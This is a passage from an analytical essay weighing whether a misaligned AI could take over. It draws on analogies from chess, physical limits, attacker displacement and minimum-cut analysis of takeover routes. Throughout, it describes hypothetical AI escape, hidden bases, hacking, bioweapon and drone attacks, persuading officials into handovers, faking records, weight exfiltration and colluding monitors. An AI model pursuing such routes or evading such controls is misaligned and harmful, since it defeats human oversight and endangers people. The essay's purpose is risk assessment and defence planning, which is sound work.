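The reasoning is sound, and it answers skeptics who think that nobody can predict a result without predicting the steps. But it needs evidence that the supposedly stronger player is stronger at the game in question. In chess, that evidence comes from ratings based on the results of many games. These put the 2021 version of Stockfish about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Under the standard formula, a player 700 points behind can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7% of the points. No such ratings exist for taking over the world. Yudkowsky's driver also has to know the city, as he says himself, and there has to be an open road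 to the airport.

### When the players start unequal

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* uses games to argue against the analogy. It argues that even a casual chess player with a full set of pieces would beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, it says, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat an AI that thinks 100 times faster, because thinking faster doesn't speed up the game. It compares an AI trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player with one drone on a map covered in enemy bases.

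This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence always wins, but people disagree about how strong the AI's starting position would be. Karnofsky's scenario begins with 300 million AI copies, and in AI 2027 the AI is running a robot economy long before it attacks. One reader of the essay thought that people would hand over control voluntarily, which would be like chess players gradually giving the AI their own pieces because it played them well.

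The real world also allows more kinds of move than chess does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but knows it will not upset the board. A person playing for high stakes might do that, or bribe the referee. *Rich domain* calls an area of activity "rich" if people cannot search all its best strategies and cannot easily use its known rules to rule out an outcome. The physical world is about as rich as an area can be.

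A reader of the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that intelligence matters more in the physical world than in chess because the world is more complex. Anyone can force a draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent, because the game is so small. Chess is larger, and the physical world is so much larger still that people may be playing it like four-year-olds on their third game. But extra moves help only a player who can tell which ones work. A chess program can calculate this because the rules specify exactly what every move does. An AI planning to build a factory or a pathogen would often have to experiment to find out.

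### Hauling, hidden knowledge and pinball

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks proponents of extinction scenarios underestimate the difficulty of acting in the physical world. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that these scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills people. In Kaveh's view, they treat the physical world as a chessboard or a computer to hack. Moving enough material to build a civilisation of machines takes a long time, and a worldwide operation would be very hard to prepare without somebody noticing.

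Kaveh's main example is the ending of AI 2027, in which the AI does most of its building openly, with government approval, and has to hide only its pathogens and its intentions, so the objection about detection applies to much less of the plan. The objection about hauling is stronger, because robots transform the world's industry in only about two years in the story. If that took 20 years, people would have much longer to discover that the AI was misaligned. The delay would not necessarily stop a handover, though, since ordinary companies would do the hauling for the AI.

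Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, makes a more general argument in *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year he formed his views. He expects people to build machines smarter than themselves, probably within a decade, but argues that intelligence "is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so he thinks it can do little where data is missing. In his example, a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would not invent all of modern science, because nobody can deduce most of it from first principles.

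Ball gives three reasons why more thinking cannot always replace waiting and testing:

- Some processes have no shortcut. If a dry planet suddenly gained rain, he argues, no computer could work out exactly where its rivers would run in 50 years faster than the rain could carve them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*.
- Experiments and new businesses take time and money, however clever the people running them are.
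- Much knowledge is not on the internet. Taiwanese law forbids the chipmaker TSMC to publish some of what it knows, and other knowledge exists only in the way its employees work together.

Ball concludes that a misaligned AI would fail to take over even if nobody had built any safeguards against it. It would need money, and it would have to deal with systems it could not predict and get past many procedures that people oversee. He thinks this combination is what makes success so unlikely. One reply to this conjunctive argument is that an AI good enough to get past one obstacle is more likely to get past the others. Ball says he would support banning AI development if an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery almost instantly.

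AI Impacts uses pinball to quantify a limit on prediction. The ball bounces between round discs, and any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), so an error the width of an atom becomes one the width of a disc. Better instruments help very little. Someone who measured the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about six bounces, and measuring 10,000 times more finely would add only about six more. Systems like this, in which small errors grow exponentially, are called *chaotic*. The weather is also chaotic, and after about ten days a detailed forecast is no better than the historical average.

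Chaos limits what an AI could predict more than what it could do. Good pinball players watch the ball and use the flippers to keep it where they can control it, without calculating its whole path. Similarly, a settler on Ball's planet who wanted water in a certain place could dig a canal. But an AI controlling a chaotic system this way has to keep intervening, and each intervention gives people another chance to notice. It would also have to keep persuading people, with the same risk of being noticed, because the effect measured in the 2026 experiments faded.

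### Replies to Ball

Ball's critics answer that an AI only needs to be better than its opponents, not omnipotent. People have driven many species to extinction without fully understanding them. The critics also ask readers to imagine an AI that already runs laboratories, power grids and much of the military before it attempts a takeover, and Ball himself expects AI to become part of critical infrastructure. One critic says no takeover story needs Ball's extreme examples, such as an AI that deduces relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, because an AI could make a bioweapon without such abilities.

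Another critic objects that Ball's argument would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. That conclusion is less absurd than it sounds, since RAND found extinction very hard to bring about by any means. The objection is stronger when applied to takeover, because armies with no special foresight have conquered countries many times. A more sympathetic reader thought the real question was how much useful work intelligence can do. This reader said that killing everyone with a disease might be implausibly hard, but that escaping from a company's computers, persuading people and scheming clearly are not.

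*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that experiments take time. They expect a superintelligence to simulate what it can, get more out of existing data, build in wide safety margins, and use its earliest experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time, but doubts that it would make something like a microscopic self-replicating factory easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

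How long physical testing takes depends on how many tests can run at once. If designing something takes 1,000 two-week experiments, running them one after another would take 38 years, but running a hundred at a time would take 20 weeks, provided that few of them depend on the results of others. Ball has written in favour of automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel to test AI's predictions quickly. Such laboratories would be very useful for medicine, but they would also weaken one of his reasons for thinking that a takeover would fail.

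Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that some systems, including living organisms, are too complex for anyone ever to understand or control fully. That is probably true, but people have often changed organisms without understanding them. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, a century before anyone identified a virus. Without full understanding, it is hard to design a new form of life to an exact specification, but much easier to alter one that already works.

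### Why software is easy to attack

The four exploits in the last section were surprises partly because researchers could look for them under unusually good conditions. A processor gives nearly the same result each time it runs the same instructions. Researchers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Attackers can buy the same chip their victim uses and test in private, then run a working attack on millions of other machines.

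Finding attacks on computers depends less on exact rules than it might seem. Timing attacks, Rowhammer and Spectre all used physical side effects that the official description of the machine left out. Researchers could find these attacks because the effects were repeatable. Unforeseen attacks can therefore come from physics as well as from code, if an attacker can repeat an experiment often enough to see the pattern.

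| Area | Does the same action give the same result? | Are retries cheap? | Can an attacker test in private? | Is a success quick to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Often not | No, tests can take weeks | Yes for cells and animals, no for spread among people | Yes, if the organism spreads |
| Industry | Mostly | No | Small prototypes only | No |
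| Politics | No | No | Hardly at all | No |
| Persuasion | Only on average | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the effect fades |

Biology lacks most of software's conveniences. Cells and animals vary, and nobody can secretly test how a new disease would spread through a city without starting an outbreak. But a pathogen copies itself, so one success could be enough. This helps explain why engineered disease worries skeptics more than most other routes.

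Industry follows well-known physical laws, and engineers can simulate a bridge or an engine quite accurately. The hard part is making many of them. A second copy of a program costs almost nothing, while a second chip factory needs as much concrete and equipment as the first, along with people or machines with the expertise of TSMC's staff.

Politics is least like software. Each coup or war happens under conditions that never quite recur, so a method that worked in one country may not work in another. A failed attempt also exposes the plotters. Smaller efforts, such as lobbying, allow more attempts, which may be why the AI in AI 2027 gains power mainly by giving officials good advice.

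**Persuasion** is the closest to software. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, compare approaches and use the best one everywhere, without anyone noticing an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure persuasion precisely because they, too, could repeat a short conversation with thousands of people.

### Two mathematical surprises of 2026

When skeptics call a feat physically impossible, proponents often reply that people are poor judges of what is possible. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes their example of a chimpanzee that climbs a tree to be safe from humans and cannot foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The example proves little about any particular feat, since some things really are impossible. In October 2026, though, AI systems overturned two beliefs of this kind, about what no method could ever do.

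One concerned a puzzle called *3-SAT*. You have some yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition names three choices and requires at least one of them to go a certain way. For example, a host might require that Ann comes, Bob comes, or Carl stays home. The question is whether any set of choices meets every condition. Thirty choices allow about a billion combinations, and each extra choice doubles the number. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but the worst-case time for every known method still grew by at least a fixed percentage with each extra choice.

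Under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method is used. Nobody had proved it, but computer scientists relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard too. On 26 October, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a subexponential method ten days earlier with no human input.

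The running time of the new methods still grows quickly, but more slowly than the hypothesis allowed. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of steps were 2 to the power of the square root of the number of choices. A puzzle with 10,000 choices would then take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for checking every combination. But 2¹⁰⁰ is still a 31-digit number, so a result like this can overturn a theory without making hard puzzles easy in practice.

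The other surprise concerned the *Fourier transform*, a calculation that splits a signal, such as a voice recording, into its separate frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. Since 1965, engineers have used one that takes about n log n steps, which for a million measurements means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer than n log n steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying large whole numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In a note on the multiplication algorithm, the mathematician David Harvey wrote that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

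In November, OpenAI went further and proved how fast the Fourier transform can be in the standard model of such calculations, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. The fastest possible method in that model takes about n times the square root of log n steps for n measurements. For a million measurements, that is around 4.5 million steps, ignoring constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice.

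### What cheap checking contributed

OpenAI's refutation and its November result both came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to check that the opening statement means what they think it means, but they do not have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. An AI can therefore produce any number of wrong proofs in private and publish only one that passes. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

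Checking was a bottleneck in Project Glasswing, where people had to examine the AI's reports by hand. Checking can take even more effort in biology or politics, and some weapons can be fully tested only by using them in an attack.

These results are good evidence against the rebuttal that an AI could not take over because nobody can think of a workable plan. Experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis mainly because decades of searching had turned up no method that broke it. The rebuttal relies on similar evidence, but far fewer people have searched, and for far less time. The Intrinsic Perspective argued that many tasks have no shortcut, giving as one reason that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the same belief,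 was false.

As with the famous exploits, though, two successes do not show how often experts are wrong, because companies rarely publicise the conjectures their AIs fail to resolve. The November result also established a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome within that model. A rebuttal based on a proved limit, or a physical one such as the energy in a warhead, is much stronger than one based on the fact that nobody has yet found a way.

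### How far each analogy reaches

AI has made rapid progress on some physical problems, as it has in games. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of each. Go programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and AI also quickly passed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins. But Go programs can learn by playing themselves, while the leading protein program learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. No such collection of results exists for most of the steps in a takeover.

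Skill at mathematics is also a poor guide to power. Kraus notes that in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the fictional AI Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it begins its takeover. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The book never said that an AI could conquer the world as soon as it could prove the hypothesis. Still, Claude's success gives no reason to think that it could run a chip factory or win a war, and mathematical genius is not good evidence that takeover is close.

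The chess argument holds for an AI that has a record of winning at the task and resources comparable to its opponents'. AI has the beginnings of such a record in one-to-one persuasion, but none in seizing or holding territory. Its record is also no evidence of how many resources people will give it, and that amount would decide the outcome of a handover.

Lessons from software apply to any part of the physical world that software controls. An AI that found a flaw in the program running one tractor or power station could attack every machine with the same program, as quickly as hackers attack websites. Such attacks are mostly useful for stopping or misusing machines. If an AI wrecked a chip factory by hacking it and then had to build another, it would still face all the difficulties that Kaveh and Ball describe.

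## When one route is closed, do attackers switch to another?

An AI that found chip factories too hard to build could try a route that doesn't need them. People who argue that AI takeover is a risk make a similar point about most obstacles. How much the ability to switch matters depends on how good the next route is.

### The best open route

Suppose an AI can attempt takeover only once, because failure would expose it. Of its three routes, hacking would succeed 30% of the time, an engineered disease 28%, and a drone attack 10%. A sensible AI chooses hacking, so the risk of takeover is 30%.

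If people close the hacking route completely, the AI chooses disease, and the risk falls only to 28%. If they close disease as well, the AI has only drones left, and the risk falls to 10%. If they close disease but leave hacking open, the risk stays at 30%, because the AI was never going to use disease. In this model, the overall risk is the chance of success on the best route still open. (The earlier sums with five routes assumed instead that the AI finds any route that would work.)

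A skeptic who proves that hacking would fail therefore rules out a route with a 30% chance of success but cuts the risk by only two percentage points. The proof still helps, because closing the disease route would now cut the risk by another 18 points, when it would have made no difference while hacking was open.

The result changes if the AI can choose not to attack. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Shulman's model, that it attacks only if its chance of success is above 20%. With hacking and disease closed, its best chance is 10%, so it does not attack. The risk falls to zero for as long as the AI still has that much to lose.

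It also matters whether the AI knows which routes are closed. If people announce that they have secured their computers, the AI uses disease instead, but if they do so secretly, it tries hacking and fails. A secret defence can therefore work better than a public one against an attacker who would otherwise switch, but it cannot deter anyone.

When attackers switch to another route or target, criminologists call it *displacement*. Researchers have looked for it among hijackers, thieves, card fraudsters and hackers, with very different results.

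### Hijackers and metal detectors

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows that over the next three years, international terrorists hijacked far fewer aircraft but carried out more kidnappings, sieges and other hostage-takings. Both kinds of attack can win ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity, so terrorists could substitute one for the other. The change may even have led to more deaths, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings.

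Comparing attacks before and after a policy can mislead, since other things were changing too. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses a more careful method on quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988. It predicts the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, then tests whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, sieges and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

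Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources, so when one kind of attack starts to require more, they switch to similar kinds. But the 1993 study also found types of attack that rose and fell together. Metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, so closing one route can reduce attacks through another.

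Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications and found only seven evaluations that met their standards. On average, airport screening reduced hijackings by about 6.3 per period (usually three months), while other kinds of attack rose by about 6.8. Averaging all the findings on screening gave a drop of about one, too small to distinguish from zero. Lum and colleagues present these averages, which look like complete displacement, only as an illustration, because the studies overlap and count different things.

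There is also some doubt about who switched. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall, but had no significant effect on terrorists. They reduced hijackings by other people, many of whom wanted money or a flight to Cuba.

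The two findings may be more compatible than they seem, because Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's data include flights that asylum seekers diverted to Cuba. Some of the drop in hijackings may therefore have come from would-be emigrants who gave up, while different people carried out the extra kidnappings. Other hijackers got around the detectors, for example with plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

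### Why many criminals give up

Guerette and Bowers reviewed measures that make ordinary crimes harder or riskier, such as better locks or identity checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises their 2009 results. They found 102 evaluations that had looked for side effects, with more than 570 separate checks in total. Of these checks, 26% showed signs of displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, and 27% showed the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also fell among unprotected targets. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare gains and losses, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

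After banks in New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that the robbers had switched to robbing banks. When policing and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had entered only because it was an easy way to make money.

These results are weaker evidence about takeover routes than they appear. The 26% is a share of checks, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Almost half of the checks tested only whether crime had moved to another place. Only 49 tested for a change of method, which is closest to a change of route, and 11 found one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that many of the studies were not good enough to settle the question. For example, thieves who moved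 to online fraud might not have shown up in local police figures.

### Card fraud and email attachments

Professional criminals are a harder test. Payment cards with a chip are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic strip, but the chip doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website. Between 2015 and 2016, chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending in the United States, and fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Reg Report (2018) shows that all in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud, mostly online and by phone, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

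Some of the increase in remote fraud came from people shopping more online. The Federal Reserve also measured fraud as a share of spending, which adjusts for this. Remote fraud rose from about 15.5 cents to 18.7 cents per $100 spent. At the old rate, remote fraud in 2016 would have been about $3.8 billion, so the higher rate accounts for roughly $0.8 billion of the increase. In-person fraud fell by about the same amount.

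Complete displacement would look like this, but we can't tell from one year's figures whether the same criminals switched to remote fraud, which might have been rising anyway. The Atlanta Fed (2019) gives both explanations for remote fraud in Britain, which also has chip cards. Remote fraud there reached £409.4 million in 2017, out of £566 million for all card fraud.

Hackers switched methods quickly after Microsoft announced, in October 2021 and February 2022, that Office would block *macros* from the internet by default. Macros are small programs inside Office documents that criminals had long used to infect computers. The security company Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use in the email campaigns it tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Paganini's (2022) *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft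 blocked macros by default* reports that the use of container files (which hold other files) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same period.

Hackers began switching methods before the block was fully in place. Microsoft suspended it in early July 2022 and resumed it later that month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An alternative was already available, because the block applies to files that Windows has labelled as coming from the internet, and a security firm had shown in 2020 that container files could get around the label.

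Early in 2023, several criminal groups began using attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March, and thinks this is likely because Microsoft began blocking dangerous files inside OneNote documents. By then, attackers were using other file types more often.

These figures count campaigns, not victims. If shortcut files fool fewer people than macros did, Microsoft's block reduced the harm even though the hackers kept attacking. Nobody knows whether the block corresponds to a drop from 30% to 28% or from 30% to 10% in the three-route model.

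### What decides whether attackers switch

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three factors that affect whether offenders switch: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether there are other opportunities nearby. If the local supermarket installs alarms, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one, but somebody stealing to pay for an addiction might. Even motivated criminals need time to learn a new method, so blocking the old one at least delays them.

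| Attackers | Nearest alternative | How much they switched |
|---|---|---|
| Casual and street criminals | Often unfamiliar, distant or less rewarding | Usually partly or not at all |
| Hijackers | Kidnappings and sieges, which also win ransoms and publicity | Perhaps fully in number of attacks, though the same people may not have switched |
| Card fraudsters | Using stolen card numbers online | Perhaps fully, within about a year |
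| Hackers who send infected email | Other file types that can carry the same malicious code | Quickly and repeatedly |

The fraudsters and hackers needed to change only one step. A gang that could no longer use macros kept its mailing lists, malicious code and ways of making money. An attacker moving from hacking to engineered disease would have to replace almost everything.

### Which attacker would an AI resemble?

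A determined, capable AI might switch as readily as the hackers. If it wanted control, it would have as much reason to take one route as another. Its general ability would make it familiar with many methods, and its copies could prepare several in parallel. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that standard game theory models assume both players know every available move, but a much more intelligent player might predict its opponent's strategy and have moves the opponent doesn't know about. Closing a known route might achieve very little against such a player.

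The opposite answer is that an AI would be more like a criminal far from the next opportunity. It may know a lot about biology but have no laboratory, money or helpers. If people blocked its hacking plan, it would have to prepare a different kind of attack, and each purchase or message would give them a chance to notice. Preparing would also take time, and its developers might replace it before it was ready.

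The same essay also gives a reason to doubt the motive. It describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at its task or misunderstand its instructions, but it does not generally pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. An AI like that might try another shortcut if people blocked the first, but it would have no reason to move from hacking to disease. The essay accepts that more capable models could plot in secret.

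Bounded misalignment is a reason to expect fewer takeover attempts, but it gives little reason to expect an attempt to fail, because an AI that tries to take over is assumed to be determined. A lack of skill or opportunity could still stop it from switching routes. Lack of skill is likely to be less of an obstacle as AI improves, so defenders would do better to focus on limiting opportunity. On present evidence, they should expect almost complete switching between routes that need only software, and slower, partial switching between routes that need different equipment and people.

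### Steps that many routes share

Defenders do not have to close routes one at a time if the routes share chokepoints, and mathematicians have a way of finding the best set of steps to block. Imagine a network that starts with a misaligned AI on its company's servers and ends with takeover. Suppose it contains four routes:

- escape, secure a base, attack by hacking
- escape, secure a base, release a disease
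- escape, secure a base, attack with drones
- win officials' trust, then receive authority that nobody can take back

A *cut* is a set of steps whose removal breaks every route, and a *minimum cut* is the smallest such set. Defenders who work only on the last step of each route have to block four steps, but they need to block only two if they prevent escape and stop officials from giving away irreversible authority.

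A theorem Karl Menger proved in 1927 shows that no smaller set of steps would block every route here. The size of the minimum cut always equals the largest number of routes that have no steps in common. This network has two such routes, a seizure and a handover, so blocking any single step after the start would not be enough. If nobody builds a capable misaligned AI in the first place, all four routes disappear, but that is also the hardest thing to guarantee.

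The smallest cut is not always the cheapest. If preventing escape cost ten times as much as defending against any one attack, defending against all three attacks would be cheaper. Engineers therefore give each step a cost and look for the cut with the lowest total.

Defenders also rarely block a step completely, but even a partial block can reduce the risk a lot if several routes share that step. Suppose hacking, disease and drones, with chances of 30%, 28% and 10%, all depend on a hidden base, and better monitoring halves the AI's chance of setting one up. The three chances fall to 15%, 14% and 5%, so the risk falls to 15%. Closing the hacking route completely reduced it only to 28%.

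In counterterrorism, the equivalent is to go after a group's money, leaders and bases. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that this leaves the group with fewer resources for every kind of attack, whereas a guard protects one target. But going after the group can provoke a backlash. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and took about a year to return to their previous level. An AI has no sympathisers to recruit in quite this way, but a threat to delete it could have a similar effect by giving it less to lose.

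They also point out that countries have an incentive to leave this work to others, because when one country weakens a terrorist group, every country the group threatens benefits. A country that only protects its own targets may push the attacks elsewhere. AI companies could have the same incentive, since a company that prevents its own model from escaping pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit.

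### RAND's four requirements and the security of model weights

Some of RAND's four requirements for extinction can be met in many ways, so they are not easy chokepoints to guard.

| What RAND says an AI would need | How many things defenders must block | Does takeover need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | One, but nobody has a reliable way to check an AI's goals | No, a desire for control is enough |
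| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Many, including launch systems, laboratories and chemical plants | Yes, though people might hand it over |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Many, since it could approach anyone | Usually, though a handover needs little concealment |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | Few, mainly robots and the factories that build them | Not at first, if people keep working |

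The last requirement comes closest to being a chokepoint for extinction, because an AI could hardly replace the world's maintenance workers without a very large robot industry. But it gives little protection against a takeover that leaves those workers in their jobs.

Securing a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, is a more practical example. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. An AI that wants to escape to servers it controls has to copy its weights there or get somebody else to do so. Securing the weights therefore protects against an AI escaping by itself and against spies or criminals stealing it.

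The size of a model's weights helps defenders. If the weights fill a terabyte and the company allows only ten gigabytes a day to leave the servers that hold them, copying the whole model would take 100 days, which gives staff a long time to notice. The limit would have to cover every connection, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

But secure weights would not block every seizure. The AIs Karnofsky describes could fake their records and work against people from inside a company's servers, so the company would also have to watch what its models do there. In a handover, the weights never need to move. And if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, they can no longer be secured.

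### When closing one route opens another

Restricting access to the best models can concentrate power, and the essay on Windows on Theory describes the same conflict between control and distribution in other measures. People who fear terrorists or runaway AI also have reason to keep research secret and limit open releases, while those who fear that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else have reason to spread the technology widely and make governments and companies more transparent.

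Restricting access to capable AIs could help a misaligned AI take over, as well as helping a small group of people do so. Buterin's defences need many groups to have capable AIs that they can trust. If fewer groups had them, there would be fewer defenders, and an AI seeking a handover would have fewer people to persuade. Suppose restricting access closed the hacking route but raised the chance of a successful takeover using disease from 28% to 35%, because outsiders no longer had AI to help them detect the disease. The overall risk would rise from 30% to 35%, even though the AI had lost its best route.

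In the essay's example of how this could go wrong, a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models. The restriction is a reasonable response to the terrorists, but it means that only AI companies and the security services can use the most advanced systems. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other's progress, and one of them strikes first while it thinks it has an advantage.

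Privacy creates a similar conflict. An AI company that keeps no records of what its customers do cannot easily find someone using its model to design a weapon, but records of everybody's conversations would be useful to an authoritarian government. The essay suggests letting AI monitors, but not people, read the data under strict rules about what the monitors may report. This would work only if the monitors were trustworthy. Monitors that shared a hidden goal with the AI they were watching would fail along with it, and they would hold a lot of private information.

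Even a pause in AI development could have this effect. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete harder for customers during the pause. Checking compliance might require intrusive powers, and the pause could protect the leading companies from new competitors. The essay still considers a verified pause a serious option, and notes that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, tries to reduce the conflict by also requiring openness about research and spreading the benefits of AI widely.

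Not every safeguard involves this trade-off. A company can keep a model's weights private and still let millions of people use the model through its servers, although the company then decides who gets access. The essay recommends narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and treats a model's refusal to answer questions about biological weapons mainly as a way to gain time. It also recommends work that would help in most scenarios, such as better alignment, stronger computer security and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

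The essay's argument for detection also applies to attackers who switch routes. Its example is a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for something illicit. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try, and can try something else afterwards. But if the attempt might expose the whole operation, the officer has a reason not to start. The risk of exposure therefore counts against every route the officer might try through that model, not just the one request that a refusal would block.

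## How much weight can rest on routes nobody has thought of?

An AI whose route to takeover is blocked might switch to one that nobody has described. Proponents appeal to this possibility when they say the AI would find another way, and skeptics often treat it as an excuse. How much it should raise estimates of the risk depends on how much the existing lists of routes leave out, and people are poor judges of that.

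### Why a short list looks complete

In 1978 three psychologists published a test of whether people notice what is missing from a list. They used a *fault tree*, an engineering diagram with a branch for each possible cause of a failure, in this case a car failing to start.

In the test described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), college students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw six causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two more groups saw only three of the six causes, plus the branch for other problems. The instructions warned everyone that the list of causes was probably incomplete.

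| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
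| What "all other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The first short tree left out causes that the full-tree group blamed for 39 of every 100 failures. "All other problems" should have grown by those 39, but it grew by only about six. The students attributed the rest to the causes still listed.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did a little better on the same short tree. They put "all other problems" at 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. These "correct" figures come from comparing groups, and nobody checked them against garage records. The comparison shows that at least one group was wrong, probably the short-tree groups, because their tree left out some of the causes.

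A second study found that people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. That matters more for AI takeover, where people disagree about the total probability. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations and concluded that the main problem is availability, meaning that people give more weight to causes that come to mind easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to makes the problem worse.

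A reader who sees three takeover routes, each with a rebuttal, is in much the same position as a student with a short tree. They know that other routes may exist but will probably still give them too little weight.

### Why a long list exaggerates

Describing as many routes as possible would be the wrong way to correct for this. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities. "Death by accident" seems less likely than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both describe the same event.

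Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the fault-tree result among doctors too. They gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The other half were also given three more diagnoses, and their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%.

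In another experiment on this effect, researchers told 52 experienced doctors about a man who had just had a heart attack and asked each doctor for the probability of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

One group of medical students estimated a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay, and another estimated the chance of dying during it. Exactly one of these must happen, so the true total is 100%, and their estimates added up to 99%. The trouble comes from splitting one side of a question into several parts. When this was done, each group overestimated the chance of its own outcome compared with published figures.

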